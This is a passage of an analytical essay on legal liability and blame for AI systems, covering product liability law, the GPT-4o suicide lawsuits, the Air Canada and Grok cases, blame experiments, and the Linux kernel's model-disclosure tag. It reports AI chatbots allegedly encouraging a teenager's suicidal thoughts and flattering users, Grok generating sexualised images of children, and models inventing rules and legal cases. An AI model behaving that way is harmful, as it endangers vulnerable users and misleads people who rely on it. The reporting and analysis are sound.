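An earlier version makes a strong comparison because the provider had sold it and can hardly claim that it was impossible or too expensive to make. But it might have been worse in other ways, which a jury would also have to weigh. For example, a model that refuses every conversation about self-harm avoids some dangerous answers, but it may also turn away a person who would have accepted help.

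A later version is harder to use as evidence of a defect because it may depend on a technique that nobody knew when the injury happened. American federal courts also generally exclude evidence of safety improvements made after an injury if the claimant offers it to prove a defect, because companies might otherwise be afraid to improve their products. A claimant can still use it for some other purposes, such as showing that a disputed precaution was feasible. California's state courts, however, allow such evidence in strict liability claims under the state Supreme Court's 1974 decision in *Ault v. International Harvester*. A new version of a chatbot could therefore be admissible to prove a defect in a California state court but not in a federal court in the same city.

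Proving that a model version caused an injury takes numbers or something like them. In cases about toxic chemicals, some American courts ask whether exposure more than doubled the risk, because only then is it more likely than not to have caused a particular person's illness. The same test would work for model versions. If the version at issue gives a dangerous answer in 40 of 100 reruns and a safer version does so in 10, the risk was four times as high, and the claimant would pass. If the safer version does so in 25, the risk was only 1.6 times as high, and the claimant would have shown that a better version existed but not that it would probably have prevented the injury.

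### The suits over GPT-4o

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that he confided for months in ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-4o, and that it encouraged his suicidal thoughts when it should have ended the conversations or directed him to people who could help. They also allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to keep users emotionally engaged and cut safety testing short to get ahead of Google. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke OpenAI's terms by getting around the safeguards.

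Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025, four of them over deaths. The plaintiffs make similar allegations about GPT-4o, including that OpenAI released it despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic.

These suits name a version more precisely than most, but "GPT-4o" was a series of models. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025. On 24 April, OpenAI began rolling out an update that it later withdrew because it flattered users. That update can't have contributed to his death, so his parents' case has to be about earlier versions with the same name. In a case about someone who used ChatGPT in the last week of April, the update could be central, and OpenAI's withdrawal of it would be part of the argument about a safer design.

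In their amended complaint, the Raines cite OpenAI's earlier rules as the safer design. They allege that OpenAI had once instructed its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that it replaced this rule shortly before it released GPT-4o. If they can prove this, they will have shown that OpenAI had already used their proposed alternative. They would still need evidence that the old rule would have made a difference to Adam, who had talked to the chatbot for months.

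They might also point to a later version, GPT-5, which OpenAI said in August 2025 gave over 25% fewer undesirable responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Because the suit is in a California state court, the strict liability claim may be able to use this comparison. But a fall of 25% means GPT-4o's rate was about a third higher, well short of double. The figure is also an average over many kinds of conversation, and the difference might have been larger or smaller in conversations like Adam's. Getting closer to an answer would require rerunning his own conversations with the versions he used.

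In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that same week, in separate complaints that share long identical passages. The states allege, among other things, that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't. For that claim, what OpenAI told the public and what it knew at the time may matter more than which model answered a particular user.

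The version might also be irrelevant to OpenAI's defence. A woman has sued the company in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If the court agrees that OpenAI had no duty, it won't need to consider whether another version would have behaved better.

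### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it online, and the company that develops an AI system as a manufacturer. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long argued about whether that directive covers software.

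The release date of a version may therefore decide which law applies. Suppose a company launches a health chatbot in October 2026 and moves it to a new model the following March. If the change is a "substantial modification", the Directive treats the modified chatbot as newly placed on the market, and the new rules apply. A change is substantial if it counts as substantial under product safety law. Where that law has no test, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates a new hazard or raises the risk. A routine correction would probably not qualify, but a switch to a different model might. The company would need records of both versions to argue either way. A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year period after which claims normally expire.

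The Directive makes a provider responsible for updates for as long as it controls the product. A manufacturer of ordinary goods can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its hands. A software company can't use that defence if the defect came from its own update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also becomes a manufacturer. The bank that trains a licensed model further on its own transcripts could become a manufacturer this way.

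Under the Directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one, including an update, already exists or comes out later. The claimant has to show that the version fell short of the safety that people were entitled to expect or that the law required. A safer version can still help show what was achievable.

Injured people usually can't see inside an AI system, but under the Directive someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. In the health chatbot's case, this could include the logs that show which version gave the advice. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that what is to be presumed is likely.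 The company can try to rebut these presumptions, but it may have no evidence to do so if it kept no version records.

The Directive excludes many AI harms. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data that they don't use for work. It would not have covered Moffatt's air fare or the loss of PocketOS's database. It may not cover wrong advice either. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, instead of minutes. Under the new Directive, information is likewise not a product. A claimant could argue that a chatbot that generates dangerous advice is faulty software, unlike a newspaper that publishes it. That seems the better argument, but courts have not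 yet settled the question.

### When the operator answers anyway

Moffatt relied on negligent misrepresentation, under which a business must take reasonable care that what it tells its customers is accurate. He didn't have to prove that the chatbot was defective, or even that it was an AI. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

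A version number would not have strengthened Moffatt's claim. He had a screenshot of the answer and knew whose website it was on. Even if the airline had proved that a supplier's model wrote the answer, the airline would still have been the one that failed to check it.

A German court reasoned in a similar way about Grok. Campact, a campaign group funded by donations, complained that Grok's account on X had falsely said the group received taxpayers' money. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI. The court treated the statement as xAI's own because the company ran the account that published it. The order concerned the statement, so xAI would be in breach whether the old version of the model or a new one repeated it.

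xAI was both the provider and the operator in that case, so the court didn't have to choose between them. But neither ruling depended on how the system worked inside. Both claimants could point to a false statement and to the company that had put it before the public. Getty's claim was harder partly because it depended on how Stability had trained each model, and partly because the offending pictures had turned up all over the internet.

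### Recovering the money from the provider

Once the airline has paid its passenger, it may want the provider to pay it back, and at that point the version becomes important.

Legal scholars disagree more about how to divide responsibility between providers and deployers than about whether to divide it. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), Catherine Sharkey argues from the old principle that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. For the refund chatbot, that is probably the airline, which knows its own fare rules and could have tested a hundred refund questions in an afternoon. If a model invents rules even when given the correct ones, the provider may be better placed to prevent the harm. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would hold the people and companies behind an AI system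 to objective standards of care, since the system has no intentions for a court to examine. Miriam Buiten, Alexandre de Streel and Martin Peitz point out in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (2023) that producers find some errors hard to foresee, and that it is hard to say how closely users ought to monitor the system. Any division of responsibility may therefore leave both sides with a reasonable excuse.

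In practice the contract often decides. Providers' standard terms commonly disclaim any promise that outputs are accurate and cap what the provider will pay. To recover under its contract, the airline would generally have to prove that:

- the provider's model, and not some other component, produced the false answer
- the provider had promised something relevant about that version, such as a tested error rate or advance notice of changes
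- the version broke that promise
- the breach caused the loss, which means ruling out the airline's own prompt, fare rules and lack of testing
- the contract doesn't exclude or cap this kind of loss.

An airline that logged only an alias could fail at the first step or the third. Suppose the provider promised 30 days' notice before changing the version, and the false answers began the day after an unannounced change. The airline would have a good case if it had logged dated identifiers and run a set of test questions every week. Without those records, it could only suspect that a version change had caused the false answers.

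If both companies are liable to the victim, the one that paid can often claim a contribution from the other without relying on the contract, but it must show that the other was legally responsible for the same harm. Under American law, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and the combination caused the harm. A provider that supplies a sound general-purpose model would therefore have a good defence if it had no role in the chatbot, but a weaker one if its engineers helped write the system prompt.

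### When nobody can identify the maker

A claimant who sues a manufacturer must normally prove that this manufacturer made the product. That could be difficult if a chatbot sends requests to several companies' models, or if the reseller has disappeared.

The law often deals with this by making someone closer to the victim pay. Under the EU's new Directive, a distributor can be liable as the manufacturer if the claimant can't identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor doesn't name one within a month of being asked. A business that sells a product under its own brand can also be liable as its manufacturer, which would matter for an app that presents another company's model as its own.

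Some American states let sellers out of certain product liability claims if they name the manufacturer. In Illinois, a seller that didn't make a product can usually get a strict liability claim against it dismissed by certifying who did. A deployer could use such a rule to do exactly what critics of version labels fear, which is to name the model's maker and leave the case. But the seller must stay in the case if it had significant control over the design, knew of the defect or created it. An airline that wrote the system prompt and supplied the fare rules would have trouble showing that none of these exceptions applied.

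In a few cases, American courts have let claimants sue several possible culprits. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards the same man, and he couldn't prove whose shot had hit his eye. The Supreme Court of California made each hunter liable unless he could show that the shot wasn't his. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court heard a case about DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to pregnant women and that caused cancer in some of their daughters many years later. About 200 companies had made it, and few of the daughters could find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The court let them sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company had to pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

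The DES rule works because the pills were interchangeable, so every company created the same kind of risk. Courts have mostly refused to extend it to products that vary in how dangerous they are, such as guns. AI models vary a great deal, even between versions from one company. It would be unfair to make a provider with 30% of the market pay for 30% of a harm if its model almost never makes the mistake that caused it. The rule for the two hunters fits better when a log narrows the possibilities to two models and tests show that both providers carelessly left the same fault in them.

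Not knowing the version matters less when one company made every version that could have produced the output and they all have the same fault. The claimant knows whom to sue and can argue that the company is liable whichever version it was. Joanna Smith could accept that pictures came from v1.x without choosing among four versions because Getty's claim against Stability was the same for each.

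## Does naming the model draw blame away from companies and people?

Courts ask which person or company should pay, whatever the product is called. Critics of version labels worry mainly about newspaper readers, customers and managers, who follow no such rule when they assign blame. The critics suspect that a product that has a name and writes "I" looks like someone who acts and can therefore deserve blame. People who blame the product may then put less blame on the companies and people behind it.

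Suppose the refund chatbot runs on a model named Atlas. A reporter could write that Atlas misled a grieving customer, or that the airline did. The first wording helps the airline only if all three steps happen, but any of them could fail. Readers might see Atlas as a gadget, like a ticket machine. They might blame Atlas and the airline equally. Or they might think worse of the airline for leaving Atlas to deal with customers unsupervised.

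### Grok's "apology"

In late December 2025, at a user's request, Grok generated a sexualised image of two young girls and posted it on X. A user then asked it for a "heartfelt apology". Grok's reply expressed deep regret, blamed "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* points out that when Grok was asked for "a defiant non-apology", it dismissed the image as just pixels and advised anyone upset to log off.

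Several newsrooms nevertheless treated the first note as news. Newsweek reported that Grok had apologised, Reuters began its headline with "Grok says", and CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem. A subheading in The Guardian, which Ball quotes, attributed the promised improvements to xAI itself. Reuters later changed its headline. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) explained where the apology had come from, but still began by reporting that Grok had "admitted" generating the images. Meanwhile, the problem had not been fixed. Techdirt cites a count Wired made days later, which found at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or partly undressed in under five minutes.

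In *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, Parker Molloy argues that such headlines put the blame on the chatbot while Musk and xAI's executives escape scrutiny. Literary Hub's *Stop anthropomorphizing lines of code* draws on examples the writer Ketan Joshi collected and compares the practice to blaming a toaster for burnt bread. *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?* (Lorenz, 2026) adds that the wording makes it seem that someone has taken responsibility when nobody has.

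Lorenz's point may matter more than the question of blame. Readers of these headlines would have thought xAI had explained what went wrong and started to fix it. They might have blamed xAI as much as ever and still seen no reason to press it for an answer.

The reporters were in a difficult position, though, because xAI's automatic reply to Reuters read only "Legacy Media Lies". The technology journalist Casey Newton, whom Lorenz quotes, had some sympathy for reporters who had only Grok's text. Ball adds that the note looked like a company statement and came from an official-looking account, and that journalists want to include every side. Reporters could still have said that they had asked xAI and got no answer, and Molloy suggests showing this by putting the automatic reply in the headline.

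Regulators investigated the companies. In early January Techdirt reported that countries around the world were opening investigations. Later that month Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission each opened an investigation into X, and California's attorney general opened one into xAI. The laws they enforce put duties on companies, so a chatbot's apology could not fulfill those duties. Techdirt also warned that users who had asked for such images were taking a legal risk.

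The episode is good evidence of how the wording spread, but nobody measured whether it made readers blame xAI less. Treating a chatbot as a witness can also hurt the company that makes it. The publishers Hachette and Cengage accused Google of infringing copyright by training its model Gemini on books, and their complaint quoted text in which Gemini "confirmed" that it had been trained on a novel by N. K. Jemisin. As Ball explains, a model can't look up its own training data, so this wasn't a real confession, just as Grok's note wasn't a real apology. One of the publishers' law firms replied that it also had long word-for-word extracts from the books.

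### Tay, Tony and Charles

Psychologists test the effect of wording by giving people accounts of the same failure that differ in one respect. Three papers compare a plain description of a program with a humanlike one: *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo), *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021), and *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues). The table gives some effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

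| Experiment | Failure | Humanlike wording | Effect compared with plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joo, 163 people | An AI ranks hospital staff unfairly for vaccines, or censors news | The AI is Tay, a tall man of 30 who likes hiking and has a dog | More blame for the AI; no significant change for the company |
| Joo, 101 people | An AI shows violent videos to a child of three | The AI is Tony, who plays the guitar and "can make intentional decisions" | The AI's share of the blame rises by 0.35 and the company's falls by 0.34 |
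| Srinivasan and Abi, 372 people | A program loses an investment company's customers money | The program is "financial algorithm program Charles" | Opinion of the company falls by about 0.28 |
| Bigman and colleagues, 737 people | A program rates female job applicants below men | The program is "just like a human being", with tastes and opinions | No significant change in outrage |

Humanlike wording makes people see more of a mind in a program, though still not much of one. On Joo's seven-point scale, the story about Tay raised the average rating from 2.3 to 3.0. In the experiment by Bigman and colleagues, the humanlike description raised the program's rating for human likeness from 20 to 40 out of 100.

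People who see more of a mind in an AI also seem more willing to blame it. Blame for the AI rose by about two-thirds of a point out of seven when the AI was Tay. In an earlier study, Joo asked 180 people about real incidents, such as a photo service that labelled Black people as gorillas, and those who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it more of the responsibility. But the AI always received less blame than the company.

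It is much less clear that the company benefits. The only experiment in the table that supports this is the one with Tony, and it has several weaknesses. Joo planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.5 but found smaller ones. The results are statistically significant only because Joo tested for a change in one direction. In a test for a change in either direction, a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Joo also had not predicted that the company would be the one to benefit. Participants in the Tony condition were told that he could make intentional decisions, which is a good reason to blame him whether or not he has a name.

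Srinivasan and Abi found the reverse of what the critics fear. They told participants that a company's mistake was made by a human manager, a "financial algorithm program" or "financial algorithm program Charles". On average, participants rated the company 3.63 when the manager was blamed, 4.25 when the unnamed program was blamed and 3.74 when Charles was blamed, so the name removed most of the advantage of blaming a program. Participants could also donate part of a possible $5 bonus to a food charity through the company, and they offered an average of $1.57 after the manager's mistake, $2.05 after the unnamed program's and $1.60 after Charles's. In Brooks's *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan warns companies that giving a program a name and personality is a risk.

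It isn't clear why the name had this effect. Srinivasan and Abi think that people hold a humanlike program more responsible and then think worse of the company. But participants rated the source of the error as almost equally human whether the program was called Charles (4.26 out of 7) or had no name (4.15). A technical description can also have much the same effect as a human name. In another of their experiments, 310 people read that Twitter had shown users offensive posts. They thought worse of Twitter if the account blamed "machine learning algorithms" that learn from past data than if it blamed plain "algorithms".

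Bigman and colleagues suggest why their own humanlike description of the program made no difference overall. The description led people to see more prejudice in the program, which increased their outrage, but it may also have made them more trusting and forgiving.

### Blaming a machine at all

A company may gain more from saying a machine made the mistake than from naming the machine. Srinivasan and Abi told 157 people about a retailer's offensive charity advertisement. Those who read that a computer algorithm had designed it gave the charity an average of 21 cents out of a possible 150 through the retailer, compared with 8 cents among those who read that managers had designed it.

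Bigman and colleagues found a similar pattern for discrimination in hiring. Among 770 people, average outrage was 61 out of 100 when an algorithm had marked women down and 73 when a human resources specialist had. People seem to have been less outraged at the algorithm because they saw it as less prejudiced. Among Norwegian technology workers, the gap was larger for those who said they knew more about AI.

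In a further study by the same group, 225 men judged whether rejected applicants should win a lawsuit against the company. They rated its liability at 49 out of 100 if an algorithm had done the screening and 67 if a person had. The applicants were suing for intentional discrimination, so they had to show prejudice, and participants could reasonably see less evidence of intent when a program had done the screening. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that companies can avoid blame by using software. Participants might have answered differently about negligence, where the issue would be whether the company had tested the program.

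Other results suggest the opposite. Bigman and colleagues asked 458 people how outraged they were at the company itself. After the discrimination, average outrage was 65 when the company used an algorithm and 60 when it used a human, a difference that chance could explain. Participants were already more outraged at the company that used an algorithm before they heard of any discrimination. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people, who saw more sexism in an algorithm than in a person who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between research groups can't explain the disagreement.

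Information about who made the program had a larger effect than humanlike wording. In another experiment by Bigman and colleagues, with 783 people, a program named CompNet discriminated against women. Some participants read that the company that made it was hostile to women and paid women less. Others read that women ran the company and that it paid everyone equally. Outrage averaged 5.8 out of 7 in the first group and 5.0 in the second, a difference of 0.79 standard deviations. The first group was about as outraged as people who read that a man had discriminated. The result suggests that people will consider the company behind a named program if a report tells them something relevant about it, though the participants may simply have disliked the sexist company.

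### Whether blame moves or adds up

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask about blame. Suppose people split the blame for the false refund advice, giving 60% to the airline, 30% to the provider and 10% to Atlas. If a more humanlike description raises Atlas's share to 20%, the other two shares must fall by a total of 10 points, even if nobody thinks better of either company. If people instead rate each party's blame separately on a scale from 1 to 7, all three ratings can rise together.

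Joo used both methods. The company's blame fell in the two studies where people divided 100% of the blame among the parties, but not in the study of Tay, where they rated each party separately. In that study, blame for the other parties rose slightly, though not significantly. Joo therefore advises caution about the findings on scapegoating.

However, blame can shift from one party to another. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied how people judged humans and autonomous machines that broke or followed norms. In their third study, blaming one party more went with blaming the other less, whether the other was a human or a machine. Across all three studies, people's judgements depended on who had broken a norm, not on whether the culprit was a machine.

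Srinivasan and Abi asked 251 people about a car recall that either an algorithm or employees had caused. Participants who held the source of the error more responsible also tended to think worse of the carmaker. People who blame a faulty program may well also blame the company for using it.

*Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024) offers a finding that could explain both patterns. It used a game in which an AI misclassified mushrooms, and found that people's blame for each party depended on whether they thought that party had a duty to prevent the mistake and could have prevented it. On this view, blame shifts when new information changes what people think someone should or could have done. A model's name alone doesn't provide that information, but learning that the provider had warned the airline about the version would give people a reason to blame the airline more and the provider less.

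Whether the blame moves matters in practice because a model can't pay compensation or lose its job. The airline still has to answer if people blame it along with Atlas, but nobody does if they blame only Atlas. The division of blame into percentages resembles what American juries do in many injury cases, but a jury can't assign a share of the damages to a model.

### Delegating to escape punishment

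If a machine attracts some of the blame, people could exploit this by handing it their riskier decisions. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested this with 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten visual puzzles, then decided whether to rely on their own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was another person for some participants and an equally accurate algorithm for the rest. Another participant received money only if a randomly chosen answer was correct. That other participant could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 4 euros.

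After a wrong answer, people who had used the machine received an average bonus of €1.30, compared with €0.85 for those in the same group who had relied on themselves. In the group with human delegates, the averages were €0.83 for those who had delegated and €0.73 for those who had not. Based on these figures, the machine raised the bonus by about 35 cents more than a human delegate did, but the standard error is about 27 cents, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that using a machine protected people and using another person did not, because only the machine's effect was statistically significant.

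The participants didn't try to exploit any such advantage. They delegated to the machine 56% of the time and to another person 46% of the time, and this difference wasn't significant either. They delegated mostly when they doubted their own answers.

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) studied the effect of advice on punishment in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* Some people made selfish or generous decisions after reading advice from an AI, advice from a person, or no advice. A second group could then give up some of their own money to punish them. The second group punished selfish people less if the advice had encouraged selfishness. They punished people equally whether the advice came from an AI or a person, but held those who had followed an AI more responsible. Citing a chatbot's advice as an excuse may therefore work no better than citing a colleague's.

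### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described the opposite error, which she calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, even though that person had little control over it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had helped put them in that position.

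Experiments by Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, reported in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, support part of this idea. People blame a human more for an AI's mistake if they know the human could in theory have taken control. An "approve" button may well have the same effect. An employee who has to approve 300 AI-written letters a day can't read them all carefully, but the button makes each letter look like the employee's decision.

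A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how hard it can be to separate control from blame. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The software detected her several seconds before the crash but did not predict her path correctly. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators criticised both Vasquez and Uber's safety practices, but prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez was partly to blame, and a driver who looks away from the road has more control than the term "moral crumple zone" suggests, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person to watch a system that rarely needed help, a task people do badly.

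After the same crash, people blamed self-driving cars in general. Feier and colleagues describe how Arizonans later attacked the cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with Herzberg's death. A more exact label would at least have pointed to the right company.

A version record could protect someone in a crumple zone. Suppose the airline employs a clerk to approve the chatbot's refund letters, and complaints double in June. The clerk's manager assumes the clerk has become careless. If the log shows that the airline switched to a new model version on 1 June, and the clerk has spent as long on each letter as before, the clerk can make a good case that the new version caused the increase. Without the record, the clerk would have little evidence against the manager's assumption.

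The version alone might not be enough. The clerk would also want to show how many letters the airline expected each day, whether anyone had announced the change and whether the screen displayed the fare rules. The log could also be used against the clerk, since it probably has the clerk's name beside every approval but doesn't name whoever chose the new model. A record that names only the model and the last human to touch the output could make the crumple zone worse.

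Some people blamed for an AI's mistake could have caught it, so they aren't in a crumple zone. Leib and colleagues mention lawyers who faced fines of $1,000 to $15,000 after relying on AI for legal work. A lawyer can look up a case before citing it. Knowing which model invented a case might help the provider, but it wouldn't excuse the lawyer who cited it.

### From "Charles" to a version number

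None of these experiments varied a version label. Bigman and colleagues used product names such as SigmaEvalu8 but did not compare a named program with an unnamed one. Feier and colleagues deliberately gave their algorithm no name. The experiment with Charles comes closest, because its two descriptions of the program differed only by a name.

"Claude Opus 4.6" resembles "financial algorithm program Charles" in that both include a human first name. But the version number might weaken the impression of a person, because people don't have version numbers. It also reminds readers that a company released the product and could have released a different one, which might direct more blame to the provider. Or the number might reassure readers, because people expect the next version of a product to fix the faults of the last one. An identifier such as `atlas-2-2026-04-02` looks more like the serial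 number on a machine part, and probably suggests a mind even less. These effects are all guesses that have not been tested.

The participants read a few paragraphs about a failure and answered immediately, while an engineer or court using version records will usually have other evidence and time to study it. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how people react to news reports, such as those about PocketOS. Even for that purpose, they are dated, since Joo collected the data in early 2022, before ChatGPT made conversations with a named AI common.

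Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by giving people the refund story with the AI called "the airline's chatbot", "Atlas" or "Atlas 2, version of 2 April 2026", and telling half of each group which company made the model. They would ask separately how much each party is to blame, who should explain the mistake and who should pay. They would need about 200 people for each wording they compared to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one for Charles.

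## What happened when Linux developers were asked to name the model?

For part of 2026, the Linux kernel project told developers to name the model version whenever an AI tool helped with their code. In October its senior developers agreed to stop. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, and thousands of people from many companies write it. A developer emails a proposed change, called a patch, to a public mailing list. A maintainer, who looks after one part of the kernel, reviews the patch and may add it to the project's Git history. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, merges the maintainers' work into each release.

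As Corbet (2025) recounts, the argument began after kernel developer Sasha Levin told a conference in June 2025 that he had used a large language model (LLM) to generate a kernel patch. In a message to the mailing list that July, Levin argued that developers should disclose the LLM they used, along with their compiler and other tools.

LWN's *Leading items* (2025) describes a meeting in Tokyo that December where senior maintainers discussed the idea. Only about four of them said they used LLMs for coding. Steve Rostedt worried that a court might rule years later that a model had violated copyright, forcing a large cleanup of the kernel. Torvalds wanted to encourage disclosure without hard rules. Ted Ts'o warned that some people would lie. Levin pointed out that AI tools at least follow the documentation, and Dan Williams suggested requiring every change description to mention leprechauns.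 Levin said he would write the disclosure rule but not try to enforce it.

### Assisted-by and Signed-off-by

The rule appeared in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, which shipped with version 7.0 of the kernel. It asked developers to add a tag in this format:

```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

The agent is the AI tool, and the optional names at the end are specialised code checkers. A patch from March 2026, Hung and Wentland's *scripts/checkpatch*, had these lines in its description (email addresses removed):

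```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-4.6
Co-developed-by: Alex Hung
Signed-off-by: Alex Hung
Signed-off-by: Harry Wentland
```

The first line names the model that helped, and the second credits Hung as a co-author. The last two are legal certifications. By adding a `Signed-off-by` line, a developer certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they wrote the code or have the right to submit it under the kernel's licence. Linux adopted the certificate in 2004, after a company called SCO claimed that the kernel contained its code. Maintainers who pass a patch along add their own sign-offs, so the history records each person who handled it.

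The documentation barred AI agents from signing off. The human who submitted the patch had to review all the AI-generated code, check its licensing and take "full responsibility for the contribution". But signing off only certifies that the person has the right to submit the code. It doesn't promise that the code works, and the kernel's licence disclaims liability for damage as far as the law allows. A maintainer can make a developer explain a bad patch and can refuse the next one, but a user who lost data would struggle to get compensation from either of them.

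Maintainers don't accept a patch without a sign-off, but they were much less strict about the AI tag. One page of the documentation said that contributions "should" include it, while another said that leaving it out "may impede the acceptance of your work". In *checkpatch: add support for Assisted-by tag*, Levin (2026) proposed adding a check to the project's script for finding formatting errors in patches. The check tested only whether the tag's value had some text on each side of a colon, so a made-up entry such as `Assisted-by: Parrot:9` would have passed.

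### What the version was for

On 1 July 2026 the maintainer Christian Brauner asked why the project wanted to know exactly which assistant a developer had used. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation and writes for the news site LWN, recalled two reasons from the earlier discussions:

- If a copyright ruling went against a particular LLM, developers could find the commits it might have tainted.
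- They could do the same if an LLM turned out to be prone to particular kinds of security flaw.

Corbet would not guess whether either would ever prove useful.

In both cases, a developer would search the Git history for the model's name and get a list of commits to inspect or rewrite. That list would be only as exact as the tags, and the documentation's example, `claude-3-opus`, left out the date in Anthropic's identifier for that model. The format also had no place for the AI tool's version, which was the number that mattered in that spring's Claude Code faults.

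Some maintainers had doubted the copyright reason from the start. At the Tokyo meeting, Dave Airlie said that any copyrighted code in an LLM's patch had probably come from the kernel itself. Ts'o added that developers could already submit code they had no right to submit, for example by skipping their employer's approval process, and that this had almost never caused a problem.

### The objections of July 2026

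Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, complained that the Git history had become "a free advertising platform" for AI companies. He would have preferred no disclosure rule, but as a compromise he proposed shortening the tag to `Assisted-by: LLM`. The next day Jeff Layton proposed deleting the requirement, arguing that many people ignored it, that it advertised proprietary products, and that nobody was sure what the information was for. Laurent Pinchart (2026) replied that a separate page of guidelines would still ask for disclosure.

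The discussion started when one developer, Jori Koolstra (2026), read the documentation and followed its rule by naming the model in some clean-up commits.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, defended the tag in a reply that Koolstra quotes. He said it was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel, and he wanted more people to comply. But he didn't care about the version, writing "make up a name, all I want is the 'signal'". He wanted to know whether an LLM had helped so that he could review the patch accordingly. If he suspected that someone had left out the tag, he could ask, and anyone who lied would be responsible for it. The word "LLM" was enough for him because he needed the information before the code went in. Corbet's two reasons required the version because they concerned code that had been in the kernel for years.

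Ts'o objected to requiring a model's name because some developers use unreleased models whose names aren't public. He also thought the tool, such as Codex or Claude Code, was becoming quite relevant, since the same tool can run different models. Mauro Carvalho Chehab (2026), who quotes these remarks, saw no more reason to credit an LLM than a compiler or a search engine. He found careless AI patches easy to recognise from their useless comments and needless rewrites, and suggested teaching Sashiko, an AI tool that reviews kernel patches, to flag them. That would avoid relying on people's honesty, but it would not identify which model version wrote the code.

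Vlastimil Babka (2026) thought nobody could enforce the rule. A developer who left out the tag could deny using an LLM, and even many signs of AI writing in the patch wouldn't prove otherwise. The rule also penalised people who told the truth, because maintainers might treat tagged patches with more suspicion. David Hildenbrand (2026) said he didn't know whether a developer had used an LLM when the tag was missing, or how they had used it even when the tag was there. Another message in the thread pointed out that the project hadn't defined how much help required a tag.

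Some developers therefore wanted the tag to say what the model had helped with. One proposal gave examples ranging from `LLM # translate commit message` to `LLM # everything and I have no clue what any in here does`. Konstantin Ryabitsev taught an AI agent to write `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. Such a description would help a reviewer more than a version number, because a model that only translated the commit message is much less likely to have introduced a bug than one that designed the change. Brauner preferred to drop the kernel-wide rule and let the developers of each part of the kernel decide what to ask for.

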